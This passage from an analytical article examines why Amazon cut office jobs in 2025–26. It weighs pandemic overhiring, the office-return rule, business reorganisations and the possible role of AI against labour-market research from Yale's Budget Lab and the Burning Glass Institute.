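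### Pandemic hiring and extra layers

Amazon's most consistent explanation for the cuts has been its earlier growth. News reports often add a financial motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote that the company was making up for over-hiring at the peak of pandemic demand and trying to limit costs. Digital Watch's *Experts dismiss AI link in Amazon’s major 16,000 job cuts* found that outside experts broadly accepted the company's account of a restructuring.

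If this explanation is right, Amazon should have cut managers and the departments that grew too large, and been able to stop once it had corrected the problem. Amazon did cut many senior managers, recruiting was among the areas cut in October 2025, and the rounds became much smaller after January. But Amazon also cut many engineers and other staff who probably managed nobody.

The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the cuts correct pandemic overhiring. Amazon had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022–23 for that reason. If press estimates of its office workforce are roughly right, it then added more than 70,000 office workers by October 2025, over twice as many as it cut in the two recent big rounds. Much of that hiring came after the pandemic boom, though Amazon may well have overstaffed some teams.

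Outlook Business' *Amazon is laying off 84 employees in Seattle and Bellevue* cites a Reuters report that Amazon went ahead with layoffs because fewer people than it expected had left over the five-day office rule, which could help explain the timing. If that is correct, Amazon wanted a smaller office workforce before it decided how to get one. This better fits a company that thought it was overstaffed than one whose software had suddenly made workers unnecessary. Resignations over the office rule would also have served the same purpose as layoffs, though the totals count only the layoffs.

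### Changes to particular businesses

Amazon explains most of its smaller rounds of cuts as adjustments to individual businesses. Such cuts should be concentrated in a few teams and follow a decision to stop, merge or shrink something. The robotics cuts, for example, came soon after Amazon ended its Blue Jay project, and the July statement on the AGI group, quoted by Millward, included the phrase "sharpening our focus".

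Amazon made a much larger change in January, when it closed its Go and Fresh shops just before announcing the 16,000 cuts. People Matters' *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs as it shuts Go and Fresh* connects the two decisions and describes them as a strategic reset in favor of online grocery and Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain. Closing shops removes some office work, such as planning, property management and technical support. Nobody has published how many of the 16,000 worked on those shops, but the number is probably too small to explain a round that also affected AWS, devices and AI research.

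Reorganization is the best-supported explanation for the robotics and AGI rounds, but it partly restates what happened without explaining why Amazon changed the teams. For example, Amazon reportedly cut the whole Goodreads engineering team. It might be spending less on the site, giving its upkeep to a central team, or expecting that team to maintain it with AI. A spokesperson could describe any of these as a structure that better serves the company's priorities.

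### Do companies exaggerate AI's role or play it down?

To accuse a company of "AI-washing" is to say that it blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Crediting AI lets an executive appear ahead of competitors instead of admitting the mistake of hiring too many people. Plumb made this argument about Amazon in remarks printed by the Daily Herald. He said that a company that was "bloated in the first place" could cut staff, attribute the cuts to AI and have "a value story" for investors.

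The charge doesn't fit Amazon well, because the company has mostly denied that AI caused its layoffs. It fits other employers better. Fortune reported in November 2025 that several large companies had recently cited AI as a reason for layoffs or hiring pauses. But Amazon may get some of the same benefit without making the claim, because investors had read Jassy's forecast of a smaller workforce and could connect it to the layoffs on their own.

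Others suspect instead that AI matters more than Amazon admits. In *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, Rogelberg (2026) noted that the January cuts had raised fears of AI displacing workers even though Amazon attributed the cuts to bureaucracy. Amazon has reasons to be careful about linking the cuts to AI. Rogelberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 71% of Americans feared that AI would cause permanent job losses. Amazon also needs its employees to adopt AI tools, and they will be less willing if they think they will lose their jobs as a result.

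Amazon sells AI services to other companies, which gives it reasons both to credit AI for the cuts and to deny AI's role. Some customers want evidence that the technology saves labor, but a supplier known for replacing its own staff may attract protests and regulation. Amazon's denials that AI caused the cuts are therefore weak evidence on their own. But a motive to hide AI's role doesn't prove that the company is hiding it, and no reporter has yet documented a team at Amazon whose work AI took over before the layoffs.

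Economists are similarly unsure about individual companies. Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, said "We just don't know" when asked about layoffs that employers link to AI, according to Carrier Management.

### What labor research adds

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research center, studies whether AI is displacing workers across the US job market. It compares how quickly the mix of occupations has changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with how quickly it changed when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, employment should be shifting unusually fast out of the jobs it can do. Rogelberg reported in February 2026 that the lab had found no clear sign of such a shift.

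That result counts against the idea that Amazon's layoffs were part of a broad wave of replacement by AI, but it can't rule out replacement at one company. Even if all 30,000 jobs cut in the two big rounds had been in the United States, they would make up about one in 5,000 of the country's jobs. A study of occupations would also miss replacement if a company gave five engineers' work to four and the fifth found a similar job elsewhere. The finding dates from early 2026, before another ten months of rapid improvement in AI agents.

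A report published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if employment had kept growing as it did before the pandemic, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers named AI as a possible cause.

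The size of the shortfall depends on the trend used for comparison. If growth was unusually fast before the pandemic, later employment would look worse even if nothing had gone wrong since. Something other than AI must have started the decline, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, long before companies had AI agents that could complete office tasks alone. AI could still have deepened or prolonged it.

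The researchers also concluded that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which makes Amazon's two big rounds of cuts a poor example of the national pattern. The finding also suggests looking for AI's effect at Amazon in its hiring. If a team's workload grows by a tenth and AI lets it cope without recruiting, nobody is laid off and no tracker counts a lost job. Jassy's forecast could similarly come true if Amazon does not replace people who leave. To detect that, outsiders would need several years of figures on office hiring and departures, which Amazon does not publish.
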